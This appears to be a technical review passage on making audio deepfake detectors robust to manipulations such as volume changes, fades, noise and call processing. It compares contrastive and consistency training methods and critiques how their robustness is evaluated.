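Labels can also supply positive pairs that no simulation could produce. *ReplayFactor* (2026) describes a detector for speech that may have been played through a loudspeaker and recorded again. It treats direct and replayed human speech as positive pairs, and does the same for generated speech. The encoder learns from real differences between direct and replayed speech, and a separate part of the representation records whether the speech was replayed.

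Goel, Koppisetti and colleagues (2024) provide the best direct evidence for choosing pairs by label in speech, in *Towards Attention-based Contrastive Learning for Audio Spoof Detection*. They trained the encoder on pairs of recordings with a simpler loss, which rewards high similarity within a class and low similarity between classes. They then kept the encoder's weights fixed and trained a small neural classifier on its output. On the telephone task of ASVspoof 2021, the equal error rate was 5.64%, compared with 8.96% when they trained the encoder and classifier jointly, using an ordinary classification loss and the same augmentations. Adding a branch that compares the two recordings in detail lowered the contrastive model's error rate to 4.74%. Better augmentations had already reduced the ordinary detector's error rate from 19.48% to 8.96%, a larger gain than the contrastive loss gave.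 The contrastive stage also drew equal numbers of same-class and different-class pairs, and this balance may explain part of its advantage.

### Training the encoder and classifier together

Joint training extends the distance penalty from the previous section by applying the classification loss to both copies of a recording:

L = L_class(x) + L_class(t(x)) + λ·D(f(x), f(t(x)))

D can be any distance between the two representations, and λ again sets its weight. The classification terms require both copies to be on the correct side of the threshold. A fake whose copies score −4 and −1 meets this requirement, although the second copy is much closer to being accepted. The consistency term pulls the two representations together, including in directions that the classifier does not currently use.

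*Time-Frequency Consistency Learning for Robust Speech Deepfake Detection* (Xue, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this form in a system called TFCL. TFCL pairs clean speech with a copy processed as in an internet call, where software removes echo and noise, adjusts the volume and cuts silences. Cutting silences shifts the remaining sounds in time, so TFCL matches each moment in one copy to related moments in the other before comparing them. Another term compares how the features within each copy relate to one another. The best value of λ was 0.3. The consistency terms had little effect when λ was too small, and the detector became worse at separating real from fake speech when it was too large. TFCL withstood the processing better than a detector trained on a simple mixture of clean and processed speech.

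Abdullah and colleagues' PCL-NET pairs recordings with versions rebuilt by neural codecs. Its distance is the sum of absolute differences, with λ = 0.7. The two weights are not comparable, because each depends on the scale of its distance. For example, for unit vectors with 160 entries, the mean squared difference is 80 times smaller than the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity), so the same λ would have a much weaker effect.

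The designer also has to decide how to label the second copy. Abdullah and colleagues still label real speech as real after a codec has rebuilt it. *Diffusion Reconstruction towards Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) instead labels its own reconstructions of real speech as fake. That may help a detector recognise traces of generation, but it could also make the detector reject honest callers whose speech has gone through similar processing.

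Lysikova, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Collapse, Not Invariance*, found no reliable benefit from adding consistency or contrastive terms to the classification loss. They trained the detector AASIST3 from three random starting points with classification loss alone and with each of seven alternatives, including SimCLR's contrastive loss. Averaged over five datasets, the equal error rate was 34.9% with classification alone, 37.9% with cosine consistency and 38.0% with the contrastive loss. One consistency loss reached 30.7% from one starting point and 57.5% from another, so a single run could have suggested either that it helped or that it hurt.

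With cosine consistency, the distance between a clean recording and its manipulated copy fell by 39%, but the distance between unrelated recordings fell by 42%, so the whole representation had shrunk and the copies were no closer relative to everything else. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether invariance helps on new data, because the added losses did not increase invariance even to the manipulations used in training. Lysikova and colleagues gave these losses untuned weights of 0.01 to 0.02 and trained for at most four epochs. TFCL used a weight at least 15 times larger on a similar cosine distance, which may be why its consistency terms had a clearer effect. Lysikova and colleagues did not test losses that use labels to choose pairs.

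Pretraining the encoder before adding a linear classifier lets the designer measure invariance first and later replace the classifier with little computation. Joint training makes the encoder more likely to keep evidence of synthesis, because the classification loss rises if that evidence disappears. However, it requires a good choice of λ and lets the encoder discard whatever doesn't help detect audio from the training generators.

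### Frozen and fine-tuned encoders

After pretraining, a designer can freeze the encoder or fine-tune it by training its weights further along with the classifier's. In *Characterizing Frozen SSL Encoders and Backends for Cross-Domain Speech Deepfake Detection*, Hurt, O'Donnell and colleagues (2026) compared the two options with large encoders pretrained on general speech. They trained every detector on ASVspoof 2019 without augmentation and averaged the equal error rates over three runs.

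| Test data | XEUS, frozen | XLSR-53, frozen | XLSR-53, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 2.1% | 15.1% | 2.5% |
| ASVspoof 2021, telephone | 10.9% | 26.1% | 11.8% |
| ASVspoof 2021, compressed audio | 8.0% | 29.0% | 6.3% |
| In-the-Wild, found recordings of public figures | 34.0% | 39.1% | 24.4% |
| ASVspoof 5, crowdsourced speech | 16.7% | 39.5% | 27.8% |

Fine-tuning improved XLSR-53 on all five datasets, but frozen XEUS still outperformed the fine-tuned XLSR-53 on three of them, with fewer than 0.4 million trained weights compared with 316 million. XEUS was pretrained on over a million hours of speech in 4,057 languages, and its pretraining included removing reverberation. An encoder's pretraining can therefore matter more than whether it is frozen, though Hurt and colleagues caution that some of the pretraining data may overlap with the test sources.

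Freezing preserves an encoder's existing invariance but adds none. In *Toward Noise-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection*, Sen, Luqman and Chattopadhyay (2025) found that detectors with frozen general-purpose encoders often mistook noisy real speech for noisy fakes. Fine-tuning on speech with randomly added noise lowered the equal error rate by about 10 to 15 percentage points at signal-to-noise ratios between 10 and 0 dB. They trained only the classifier for three epochs, then the whole network for five at a tenth of the learning rate, which worked better than using a single rate throughout.

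A consistency loss also has little effect if the encoder can't change. When Lysikova and colleagues fully fine-tuned one large detector, average error rates differed by up to 12.5 percentage points between losses, compared with 0.8 points when they trained only its final layers.

### Checking whether fine-tuning erodes invariance

Fine-tuning on clean audio could undo the invariance learned in contrastive pretraining, because the loss no longer compares a recording with its manipulated copy. The evidence for this in speech is indirect. In the TFCL experiments, a detector fine-tuned on recordings without call processing had an equal error rate of 0.23% on clean speech and 22.20% on speech that had gone through the full processing chain. But Xue and colleagues did not measure the encoder's invariance before fine-tuning, so it may never have been invariant to that processing.

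Research on images shows that fine-tuning can change a network's invariance. *Post-Training Augmentation Invariance* (Eikenberry, Liu and Lee, 2025) cites a 2022 finding that standard fine-tuning can distort pretrained features, sometimes severely. In *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024), Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi pretrained some networks with the transformations that a later task required and others with different ones. After fine-tuning on 200 images, the networks pretrained with the required transformations were still clearly ahead, but the gap narrowed with 2,000 images. The narrower gap shows that fine-tuning can add a missing invariance, but not that it can remove an existing one.

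Another of their experiments suggests how an encoder could lose its robustness. They pasted small objects onto photographs and varied how well the object predicted the label. The better the object predicted the label, the more sensitive the representation became to it. If real and fake speech differ in loudness in the fine-tuning data, fine-tuning could likewise make the encoder sensitive to volume again.

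A designer can check for erosion by measuring the same recordings before and after fine-tuning:

1. Choose a fixed set of held-out recordings and make a manipulated copy of each. Lysikova and colleagues used 300 real recordings and 300 fakes.
2. Calculate A, the average distance between a recording's representation and that of its copy, and S, the average distance between different recordings.
3. Fine-tune the encoder and repeat the measurement on the same files.

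The ratio R = A/S measures how far a manipulation moves a recording relative to the spread of the whole set. Suppose A falls from 0.4 to 0.3 during fine-tuning while S falls from 2.0 to 0.6. The copies are closer together, but R has risen from 0.2 to 0.5, so the encoder has become less invariant. Speicher and colleagues use essentially the same ratio for images.

*Amortised Invariance Learning for Contrastive Self-Supervision* (2023) measures invariance by cosine similarity, which also needs to be compared with the value for unrelated recordings. A similarity of 0.95 between copies of a recording means little if unrelated recordings have a similarity of 0.90. Cosine similarity also misses changes in the length of the embedding vector, which indicates the label in a detector like CLAD.

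The designer should report S alongside R, because a collapsed encoder can have a normal R. In four collapsed runs, Lysikova and colleagues measured R between 0.57 and 0.70, within the range of the successful runs, but S was at most 0.17, compared with at least 1.85 in the others. R also varied a lot between starting points, so one fine-tuning run is not enough. Measuring each manipulation separately, and real and fake recordings separately, shows where invariance has been lost. To test whether the clean audio caused this loss, the designer can fine-tune a second copy of the encoder on manipulated recordings for the same number of steps and see whether R rises too.

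## Testing against manipulations used in training

Wu and colleagues tested whether a steadier representation leads to fewer mistakes by the finished detector. They manipulated all 63,882 fakes in the evaluation part of ASVspoof 2019 but left the 7,355 real recordings untouched. Their main measure, the false acceptance rate (FAR) at the threshold set on clean audio, shows how often an attacker succeeds. Because the real recordings were not manipulated, it does not show how often the detector would reject an honest caller on a quiet or noisy line.

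### How a useless detector can score 0%

Suppose three detectors each have an EER of 1% on clean audio, with all scores between −10 and 10. Detector A gives every recording the same score before and after processing. Detector B subtracts 100 from the score of any recording that shows signs of processing. Detector C gives every such recording a score of −100.

| Measurement | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
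| FAR on processed fakes, clean threshold | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| FRR on processed real speech, clean threshold | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| EER, processed fakes against clean real speech | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| EER, processed fakes against processed real speech | 1% | 1% | 50% |

B and C would reject all 7,355 real recordings after any processing, yet their FARs are perfect, while A, the only invariant detector, has the worst FAR. Only the FRR on processed real speech shows that both B and C fail. The EER with both classes processed shows that C fails, because C's scores no longer carry any information. It does not show that B fails, because processing lowers B's scores by 100 points and recalculating the EER lowers the threshold by the same amount.

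Wu and colleagues also report an F1 score, which combines the share of accepted recordings that are real with the share of real recordings that the detector accepts. Their figures match a calculation that uses only clean real recordings, so the F1 score has the same gap. B and C would get 99.5%, and A would get 95.3%.

Some real detectors behave much like B or C. In *DeePen*, Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) applied 17 kinds of processing to both real and fake speech and measured accuracy on each class separately. The table shows the share of ASVspoof 2019 recordings that four published detectors classified correctly. Each figure is based on about 100 recordings. W2V2 combines a large pretrained speech encoder with an AASIST classifier.

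| Detector | Original: real / fake | Time-stretched: real / fake | White noise: real / fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet2 | 100% / 93% | 14% / 98% | 100% / 18% |
| RawGAT-ST | 100% / 98% | 5% / 100% | 11% / 95% |
| W2V2 | 100% / 99% | 3% / 99% | 99% / 91% |
| LCNN | 99% / 85% | 94% / 85% | 43% / 70% |

The first three detectors reject between 86% and 97% of stretched real speech, so testing only fakes would wrongly suggest that stretching hardly affects them. This helps to explain why every existing detector in the CLAD experiments, including RawNet2, let through fewer fakes after stretching. However, Müller and colleagues slowed speech to as little as 0.8 of its original speed, so CLAD's milder settings may cause detectors to reject less real speech.

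Other kinds of processing cause the same error. In *AUDDT* (2025), a benchmark of detectors, a pretrained model classified 82% of software-enhanced real recordings as fake. *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (2026) found that AASIST often mistakes compression artefacts in real speech for signs of forgery. Abdullah and colleagues avoid the gap in CLAD's test by compressing both real and fake recordings.

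AASIST's FAR falls from 0.83% on clean audio to 0.07% with white noise at 15 dB. Wu and colleagues treat this as a strength, which they attribute to AASIST's ability to recognise noisy audio as a possible deepfake. It would be a defect if AASIST also treated noisy real speech as a possible deepfake.

CLAD's own figures need the same caution. Its FAR is below the clean value of 1.11% in 28 of the 33 test settings, so manipulation still affects its scores. At a tenth of the volume the FAR is 0.06%, which means the detector rejects at least 670 quiet fakes that it accepts at full volume. Lowering the volume evidently moves the score towards "fake". CLAD has some protection against rejecting quiet real speech, because its pretraining manipulates real recordings too, but the test does not measure how well this works.

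### CLAD against existing detectors

CLAD defends against attackers far better than the four existing detectors do. The two not yet mentioned are Res-TSSDNet, another network that works directly on the audio samples, and SAMO, which uses AASIST's architecture with a different training objective. The table shows FARs for some of the settings.

| Manipulation of the fakes | RawNet2 | AASIST | Res-TSSDNet | SAMO | CLAD |
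|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.60% | 0.83% | 1.63% | 1.09% | 1.11% |
| Volume × 0.1 | 36.62% | 9.12% | 10.11% | 7.67% | 0.06% |
| Half-sine fade over the whole recording | 30.42% | 31.22% | 11.55% | 28.24% | 0.80% |
| White noise, 15 dB | 18.00% | 0.07% | 51.28% | 0.22% | 0.11% |
| Rain, 20 dB | 8.68% | 0.10% | 40.37% | 0.58% | 0.23% |
| Resampling to 17,000 Hz | 3.67% | 1.25% | 2.08% | 1.55% | 1.63% |

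CLAD's highest FAR in any setting is 1.63%, under resampling, where AASIST and SAMO do slightly better. Combining two manipulations doesn't raise that maximum. RawNet2, by contrast, accepts 86.5% of fakes when their volume is reduced to a tenth and white noise is added.

The shape of a fade greatly affects how many fakes pass, and shapes that silence the edges more let more through. With t running from 0 at the edge of the recording to 1 at the end of the fade, the usual half-sine fade multiplies the samples by (1 − cos πt)/2, the linear fade by t, and the quarter-sine fade by sin(πt/2). At t = 0.1, these leave 2%, 10% and 16% of the amplitude. AASIST's FARs for the three shapes are 31.2%, 9.6% and 3.8%, and the FARs of the other existing detectors follow the same order.

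A likely reason is that a strong fade resembles the longer silences at the start and end of real recordings, which are described in King's review. Müller and colleagues' results support this. When they inserted up to two seconds of silence at the start, RawNet2's accuracy on fakes fell from 93% to 44% and RawGAT-ST's from 98% to 59%, while both still accepted at least 96% of real recordings. In contrast, LCNN rejected 89% of the real recordings.

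CLAD's method also helps the other networks. With RawNet2 as the encoder, the FAR when the volume is reduced to a tenth drops from 36.6% to 0.4%, and with Res-TSSDNet the FAR under white noise drops from 51.3% to 0.03%. But the maximum FAR of 1.63% applies only to the version built on AASIST. The RawNet2 version reaches 7.1% under half-sine fading and 8.2% with a ticking clock, the latter slightly above the original RawNet2's 7.7%.

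These results do not show that contrastive learning is responsible for the difference. Wu and colleagues ran the existing detectors with their published weights, which had not been trained on CLAD's set of manipulations. CLAD also differs from those detectors in three ways at once: its augmentation, its contrastive loss and its length loss.

### Separating the loss from the augmentation

To separate these causes, Wu and colleagues trained four versions of AASIST on manipulated recordings. The first used plain augmentation, with only the ordinary classification loss. The second used the contrastive loss before training the classifier, the third added the length loss to ordinary training, and the fourth, CLAD, used both losses. The table shows the FAR for each manipulation, averaged over its settings.

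| Manipulation (number of settings) | Plain augmentation | Contrastive loss only | Length loss only | Both (CLAD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.02% | 4.36% | 2.00% | 1.11% |
| Volume (2) | 2.50% | 0.56% | 8.06% | 0.38% |
| Fading (7) | 6.18% | 2.63% | 2.69% | 0.82% |
| White noise (3) | 0.83% | 3.78% | 4.51% | 0.47% |
| Environmental noise (7) | 2.83% | 3.77% | 6.42% | 0.83% |
| Time stretching (4) | 0.32% | 0.81% | 8.44% | 0.07% |
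| Echo (3) | 0.25% | 1.21% | 7.10% | 0.10% |
| Time shifting (3) | 1.96% | 3.80% | 2.87% | 0.89% |
| Resampling (4) | 3.07% | 4.56% | 2.34% | 1.12% |
| All 33 settings | 2.75% | 2.84% | 5.04% | 0.65% |

The contrastive loss alone beats plain augmentation in eight of the 33 settings, all of them volume changes or fades. The largest gain is under half-sine fading, where the FAR is 11.47% with plain augmentation, 1.95% with the contrastive loss, 4.43% with the length loss and 0.81% with both. Plain augmentation does better in the other 25 settings, and the two averages are almost equal. Plain augmentation works well for noise, echo and stretching but poorly for fading, so the results only partly support Wu and colleagues' conclusion that conventional supervised training has difficulty with such varied manipulations.

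The contrastive loss compares better when each version is measured against its own clean result. Manipulation raises the FAR above its clean value in four settings with the contrastive loss alone, by at most 1.5 percentage points, and in 13 settings with plain augmentation, by up to 8.5 points. The contrastive version is thus harder to attack by manipulation but is a weaker detector on clean audio, probably because it was trained without labels and so learned to push apart recordings of the same class.

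The length loss shows the opposite pattern. It improves the result on clean audio, but all 33 manipulations make the detector worse than it was on clean audio. Halving the volume raises its FAR from 2.00% to 13.87%. This may be partly because the detector represents real speech by short vectors, and a quieter fake could produce a shorter vector. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the FAR is only 2.24% at a tenth of the volume.

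Using both losses together cuts the average by three-quarters compared with plain augmentation, but neither loss alone lowers it. CLAD equals the plain version in one setting and beats it in the other 32. These results support combining contrastive training with label information, but give little support for contrastive training alone.

The size of the gain is uncertain for two reasons. Wu and colleagues give one figure per version, without the spread between training runs, and Lysikova and colleagues found that the starting point of training alone can change a detector's error rate drastically. The plain version may also be unusually weak. Its clean EER is 3.02%, whereas the original AASIST paper reported an average of 1.13% over runs without these manipulations. A better-tuned baseline might have stayed closer to that figure, leaving CLAD less to gain.

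### Consistency losses for processed calls

The TFCL experiments on simulated internet calls provide a second comparison. Xue and colleagues added echo and noise to ASVspoof 2019 and ran it through a processing chain that ends with noise suppression, automatic gain control and silence removal. Training and testing used the same kinds of processing but different rooms and noises.

TFCL's first consistency loss uses a technique called attention to match moments whose timing differs between the two copies. Suppose a vowel at moment 50 of the clean copy falls at moment 30 of the processed one. Attention scores how well each moment in the processed copy matches the vowel, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of those moments. If moment 30 scores 6 and each of 99 other moments scores 0, moment 30 gets 80% of the weight. The loss is one minus the cosine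 similarity between the original moment and this average, and training applies it in both directions.

For the second loss, the program computes a table, K, of how similar each copy's rows of features are to one another, and centres it. It then measures

loss = 1 − ⟨K_clean, K_processed⟩ / (‖K_clean‖·‖K_processed‖)

where the fraction is in effect the cosine similarity between the two tables. If processing doubled every feature, all the similarities would quadruple but the fraction would stay at 1, so the loss would be zero. It penalises a change in the pattern and ignores a change in overall scale.

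The table gives EERs for three detectors that pair the same pretrained encoder, XLS-R, with different classifiers. "Mixed" means training on clean and processed speech with only the classification loss.

| Classifier and training | Clean | After noise suppression | After gain control | After the full chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST, clean speech only | 0.23% | 5.81% | 12.70% | 22.20% |
| AASIST, processed speech only | 7.06% | 9.75% | 9.12% | 11.84% |
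| AASIST, mixed | 0.52% | 6.31% | 7.15% | 17.39% |
| AASIST, mixed with consistency | 0.55% | 3.91% | 4.84% | 9.78% |
| Nes2Net, mixed | 0.46% | 14.49% | 12.17% | 15.58% |
| Nes2Net, mixed with consistency | 0.56% | 5.04% | 5.91% | 11.08% |
| MultiConv, mixed | 0.91% | 8.49% | 9.37% | 14.76% |
| MultiConv, mixed with consistency | 0.76% | 5.44% | 7.12% | 11.76% |

With all three classifiers, the consistency losses lower the error at every stage of the chain and hardly affect it on clean speech. This is better evidence for comparing copies than CLAD's ablation, because the result holds for three detectors and the researchers processed real speech as well as fakes. A detector like C would do badly on this test, but the test would still not reveal one like B, because the researchers recalculated the threshold for each condition.

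In *RTCFake*, Xue, Yi and colleagues (2026) used real services instead of simulation. They sent real and synthetic speech through Zoom, WeChat and five other platforms and recorded the output, which gave them matched pairs of original and transmitted speech. Mixed training gave an overall EER of 7.33%. Penalising the squared difference between features at matching moments lowered it to 6.55%. Averaging the features over each phoneme (a single speech sound, such as a vowel) before comparing them lowered it to 5.81%. The phoneme version also had the lowest error on speech that had not gone through any platform, at 4.84%, compared with 5.42% for a detector trained only on such speech.

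Outside speech, Sadhu (2025) found in *Improving Audio Event Recognition with Consistency Regularization* that training a model to make similar predictions for two altered copies of the same recording improved sound recognition, even when the baseline already used heavy augmentation. The main contrary result is from Lysikova and colleagues, who found no reliable benefit for detectors, although they gave the consistency terms very small weights.

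### Pairs without a pair loss

TFCL's gain may not come entirely from its two losses. Removing the timing loss raises the EER after the full chain only from 9.78% to 10.48%, and removing the pattern loss raises it to 10.99%. Perhaps each loss can largely replace the other. But TFCL also puts both copies of a recording through the network in the same step, which alone might help, and the experiment doesn't include a version with the pairs but neither loss. Mixed training is also a weak baseline, since training on processed speech alone gives a much lower error after the full chain, 11.84% against 17.39%.

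Truong, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested something close to the missing version in *Addressing Gradient Misalignment in Data-Augmented Training for Robust Speech Deepfake Detection*. They trained on each recording together with an augmented copy, but never compared the representations. With XLS-R and AASIST, the combination that TFCL uses, the EER on the In-the-Wild collection was 6.2%, compared with 10.5% for ordinary augmentation. With two other classifiers, pairing made the EER slightly worse, at 8.0% against 7.8% and 7.6% against 6.7%. The comparison is rough because the figures for ordinary augmentation come from earlier papers with different settings, but it suggests that pairing could account for part of TFCL's improvement with AASIST.

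They also noticed that the two copies often pull the network's weights in conflicting directions. In about a quarter of training steps, the gradient g from the original and the gradient h from the augmented copy had a negative dot product, meaning that a step that helped one would tend to harm the other. Their remedy removes the conflicting part:

g′ = g − (g·h / ‖h‖²)·h

and does the same for h. If g = (1, 0) and h = (−1, 1), for example, their dot product is −1. The corrected gradients are (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), and neither now opposes the other copy's original gradient. With this correction, all three classifiers did better than with ordinary augmentation, with EERs between 5.4% and 6.5%. Keeping the updates compatible may therefore achieve some of what a pair loss does, without requiring the two representations to be equal.

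### Cheaper defences

Defending against volume attacks requires no special training. Dividing every recording by its loudest sample would remove the attack that raised RawNet2's FAR to 36.6%, provided the training recordings were treated the same way. But if an attacker adds one full-scale click to speech that peaks at a tenth of full scale, the division leaves the speech as quiet as before. Dividing by the root-mean-square level is safer. In a recording of 64,600 samples where that level is 0.02, such a click raises it by only about 2%.

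Neither kind of division undoes a fade, which Wu and colleagues regard as the harder problem. Automatic gain control could in principle undo much of a fade by raising the quiet passages, but it also raises any noise in them. In the simulated calls, the gain-control step increased the published AASIST detector's EER from 15.2% to 43.6%. Gain control did much less harm when the researchers applied it alone, so the earlier processing probably worsened its effect. A designer who levels the volume this way should at least train the detector on levelled speech.

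Removing noise before detection has given mixed results. Wu and colleagues tried a Wiener filter, which turns down the frequencies where noise dominates, and found it unsatisfactory. They also worried that newer enhancement software would leave artefacts and cause false alarms. The 82% error rate on enhanced real speech in *AUDDT* supports this concern. But Li, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption*, passed corrupted recordings through a commercial enhancement tool and found that detectors became more accurate, especially on noisy recordings and MP3 files.

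Plain augmentation remains the most important alternative, and it can do much better than it did in CLAD's ablation. Müller and colleagues retrained a W2V2-type detector on all 17 of their manipulations, without a pair loss. Accuracy, averaged over five runs and over real and fake speech, rose from 82.0% to 94.9%. On time-stretched recordings it rose from 51.5%, little better than guessing, to 84.5%. On unprocessed recordings it fell only from 99.4% to 99.1%. They did not train a version with a pair loss, so it is unknown how many of the remaining errors a pair loss would have removed.

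*Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026) reports that augmentation made a detector significantly worse, even though training used the same types of noise, speed change and volume change as the test. The test used speeds from 0.5 to 1.5 times the original, a much wider range than the 0.9 to 1.1 in CLAD's tests, so the strength of the manipulations may explain why the results differ.

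## Testing against manipulations left out of training

CLAD's training had included every kind of manipulation in its main test. To see how well it handles an unfamiliar one, Wu and colleagues trained eight more versions, leaving out a different manipulation each time, and tested each version on fakes altered with the manipulation it had missed. This simulates an attacker who uses a manipulation the designer didn't anticipate.

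### CLAD with one manipulation missing

The table shows FARs at the threshold set on clean audio, for one setting of each manipulation. "Reduced CLAD" is CLAD trained without the manipulation in that row. AASIST and RawNet2 are the published detectors, which were not trained on these manipulations.

| Manipulation | Reduced CLAD, clean fakes | Reduced CLAD, manipulated fakes | Full CLAD | AASIST | RawNet2 |
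|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume × 0.1 | 1.49% | 7.39% | 0.06% | 9.12% | 36.62% |
| Half-sine fade | 2.24% | 6.19% | 0.80% | 31.22% | 30.42% |
| Resampling to 17,000 Hz | 2.11% | 3.04% | 1.63% | 1.25% | 3.67% |
| White noise, 15 dB | 2.61% | 1.12% | 0.11% | 0.07% | 18.00% |
| Time shift, 1 second | 1.26% | 0.87% | 0.93% | 0.75% | 3.99% |
| Environmental noise (rain) | 1.96% | 0.59% | 0.23% | 0.10% | 8.68% |
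| Echo, 62.5 ms at 0.2 | 1.76% | 0.28% | 0.21% | 0.23% | 3.55% |
| Time stretching, 0.9 | 2.03% | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.16% |

For volume, the text of the paper gives 7.19% and its table 7.39%, a discrepancy too small to affect any comparison here.

Wu and colleagues conclude that CLAD beats the existing detectors on unknown manipulations in most cases, but this depends on the detector. The reduced versions of CLAD beat RawNet2 in all eight tests, Res-TSSDNet in six and SAMO in three. AASIST is the fairest comparison because CLAD uses the same network. The reduced versions beat it in two tests, tied in one and lost in five.

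Several of AASIST's wins are narrow, and they partly reflect the reduced versions' higher FARs on clean audio. Most of these tests are little evidence of robustness, because AASIST accepts fewer fakes under noise, rain, time shifting, echo and stretching than it does on clean audio. Only volume, fading and resampling raise AASIST's FAR, and they raise the reduced versions' FARs too. CLAD helps most clearly against fading, which adds 30.4 percentage points to AASIST's FAR but only 4.0 to that of the CLAD version trained without fades. The increases are 8.3 and 5.9 points for volume, and 0.4 and 0.9 for resampling.

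For each manipulation, the version that trained without it can also be compared with the seven that trained on it. The FARs of those seven range from 0.49% to 4.25% at a tenth of the volume and from 2.00% to 3.60% under fading, so leaving out either of these manipulations does real harm. Under resampling they range from 1.72% to 3.52%, and the version that trained without it falls within that range, at 3.04%.

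For stretching, echo and time shifting, the version trained without that manipulation did at least as well as every version trained with it. The low FAR for stretching may reflect a lack of invariance, because an encoder not trained on the artefacts may still treat them as signs of forgery.

The experiment also lacks an important control, AASIST trained with plain augmentation and the same manipulation left out. Without it, it is unclear whether the protection against unseen fades comes from CLAD's losses or simply from training on the other seven manipulations. An indirect comparison suggests that it comes from the losses. In the ablation, the model trained with plain augmentation that included fades still accepted 11.47% of half-sine-faded fakes, nearly twice as many as the version of CLAD trained without fades. But the plain-augmentation model was weak even on clean audio, and each figure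 comes from a single model.

Another limitation is that removing one manipulation usually leaves a similar one in training. Volume changes and fades both rescale the samples, white noise and rain both add sound, and stretching and resampling both change the duration. Training on a similar manipulation doesn't always help, though. At a tenth of the volume, the version trained with fades but without volume changes did only slightly better than AASIST, perhaps because a fade always leaves some of the recording near full volume.

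### Matching recordings under unfamiliar distortions

Results in audio fingerprinting are more encouraging. *Contrastive Unsupervised Learning for Audio Fingerprinting* (Yu, Du and colleagues, 2020) uses MoCo to train an encoder that finds the original of a distorted recording in a database. The goal was to identify soundtracks edited for online videos, where changes of speed and pitch are common.

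They trained on 1,092,009 speech clips from interviews with celebrities and 340,000 music tracks. For each 2.5-second snippet, the program made two distorted copies as a positive pair. It chose from seven distortions:

- white noise
- pitch shifts of up to five semitones
- speed changes of up to 20%, which also alter the pitch
- tempo changes of up to 20%, which don't
- a filter that removes frequencies below 2,000 Hz
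- a filter that removes frequencies above 300 Hz
- two successive echoes

Each distortion had a 30% chance of being applied, so a copy received about two on average and 8% of copies received none. The temperature, momentum and batch size were the same as for MoCo on images. Unlike standard MoCo, the program added the new keys to the queue before computing the loss, so the other recordings in the batch also served as negatives.

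To identify a recording, the system divides it into overlapping 2.5-second segments, finds the nearest stored segment for each, and returns the recording with the most matches. Yu and colleagues tested this by distorting 36,237 speech clips and 5,000 ten-second music clips with random combinations of manipulations and comparing them with the originals. They tried five encoders, all standard image networks applied to spectrograms. The encoder that did best on speech identified 84.5% of the speech clips and 99.6% of the music clips. The others identified between 72.6% and 80.7% of the speech clips and at least 99.3% of the music clips. A system built like Shazam, the music-recognition app, identified 0.0% of the speech clips and 3.4% of the music clips.

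Two distortions were used only for testing: equalisation (changing the balance between frequency bands) and MP3 compression at 32 kilobits per second. The hit rate was 100% for both, on speech and on music.

This test is much milder than CLAD's. The two new distortions were evidently applied one at a time, since the encoder missed at least 15% of speech clips under the usual combinations. Equalisation also resembles the two filters used in training, which are extreme forms of it. Both distortions leave the words, voice and melody intact, and these are enough for the encoder to find a match, whereas a fake-speech detector may need faint traces that MP3 compression removes.

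Matching also tolerates much larger movements of the representation. Suppose a distorted clip has a similarity of 0.6 to its original and at most 0.3 to any other recording. The system still finds the right match, although the clip's unit vector has moved by √(2 − 2 × 0.6) = 0.89. The same movement could change a detector's score by up to 4.5 if the classifier's weight vector has length 5.

Newer fingerprinting systems give less uniform results. In *Applicability and Generalization of Audio Fingerprinting Methods to Speech*, Altwlkany, Selmanovic and colleagues (2026) tested the published weights of two contrastive systems, GraFPrint and PTC, on 1,100 speech recordings per distortion. GraFPrint coped well with G.711, a telephone codec that stores samples with uneven precision, although it had not been trained on this kind of distortion. PTC matched 93% to 95% of segments after a pitch shift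 of half a semitone but only 42% to 53% after a full semitone. Altwlkany and colleagues suggest that PTC had too few pitch-shifted examples in training. Of the wrong recordings PTC returned under pitch shifting, 29.7% were by the right speaker and none had the right words.

### Similarity between training and test distortions

Research on images may explain why robustness sometimes carries over to manipulations left out of training. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained image classifiers with various augmentations and tested them on motion blur, which was not among them. Geometric augmentations such as shifting helped considerably, while colour changes didn't help. The training program overlaid several altered copies of each image, and overlaid shifted copies look much like motion blur, so the classifiers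 had in effect trained on something close to the test distortion.

To measure this similarity, they passed images through a network trained without the augmentations under study. A transformation t gets the vector

v(t) = average of h(t(x)) − h(x)

where h(x) is the network's representation of image x, so v(t) describes how t typically moves an image. The distance between a set of augmentations A and a test distortion c is then

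d(A, c) = minimum over a in A of ‖v(a) − v(c)‖

with v(c) averaged over random versions of the distortion. They call this the minimal sample distance.

Suppose, for audio, that v has two entries, one for the change in loudness and one for added noise. A fade left out of training has the vector (−3, 0.2), and the training set contains halved volume at (−2, 0) and white noise at (0, 4). The fade is 1.02 from halved volume and 4.84 from white noise, so the minimal sample distance is 1.02. The average of the two training vectors is 2.69 from the fade, but that figure would be misleading, because adding white noise to the training set doesn't make halved volume less useful against fades.

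An experiment by Mintun and colleagues supports taking the minimum. When they trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels), the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it, so a small share of similar examples was enough.

They then trained a classifier on each of the 512 possible combinations of nine basic augmentations and tested it on 15 distortions. For 12 of the distortions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6. One of the exceptions was brightness, perhaps because it is a single simple property that already varies a lot from image to image. Volume is the counterpart of brightness in audio, so distance may also be a poor predictor of robustness to volume changes.

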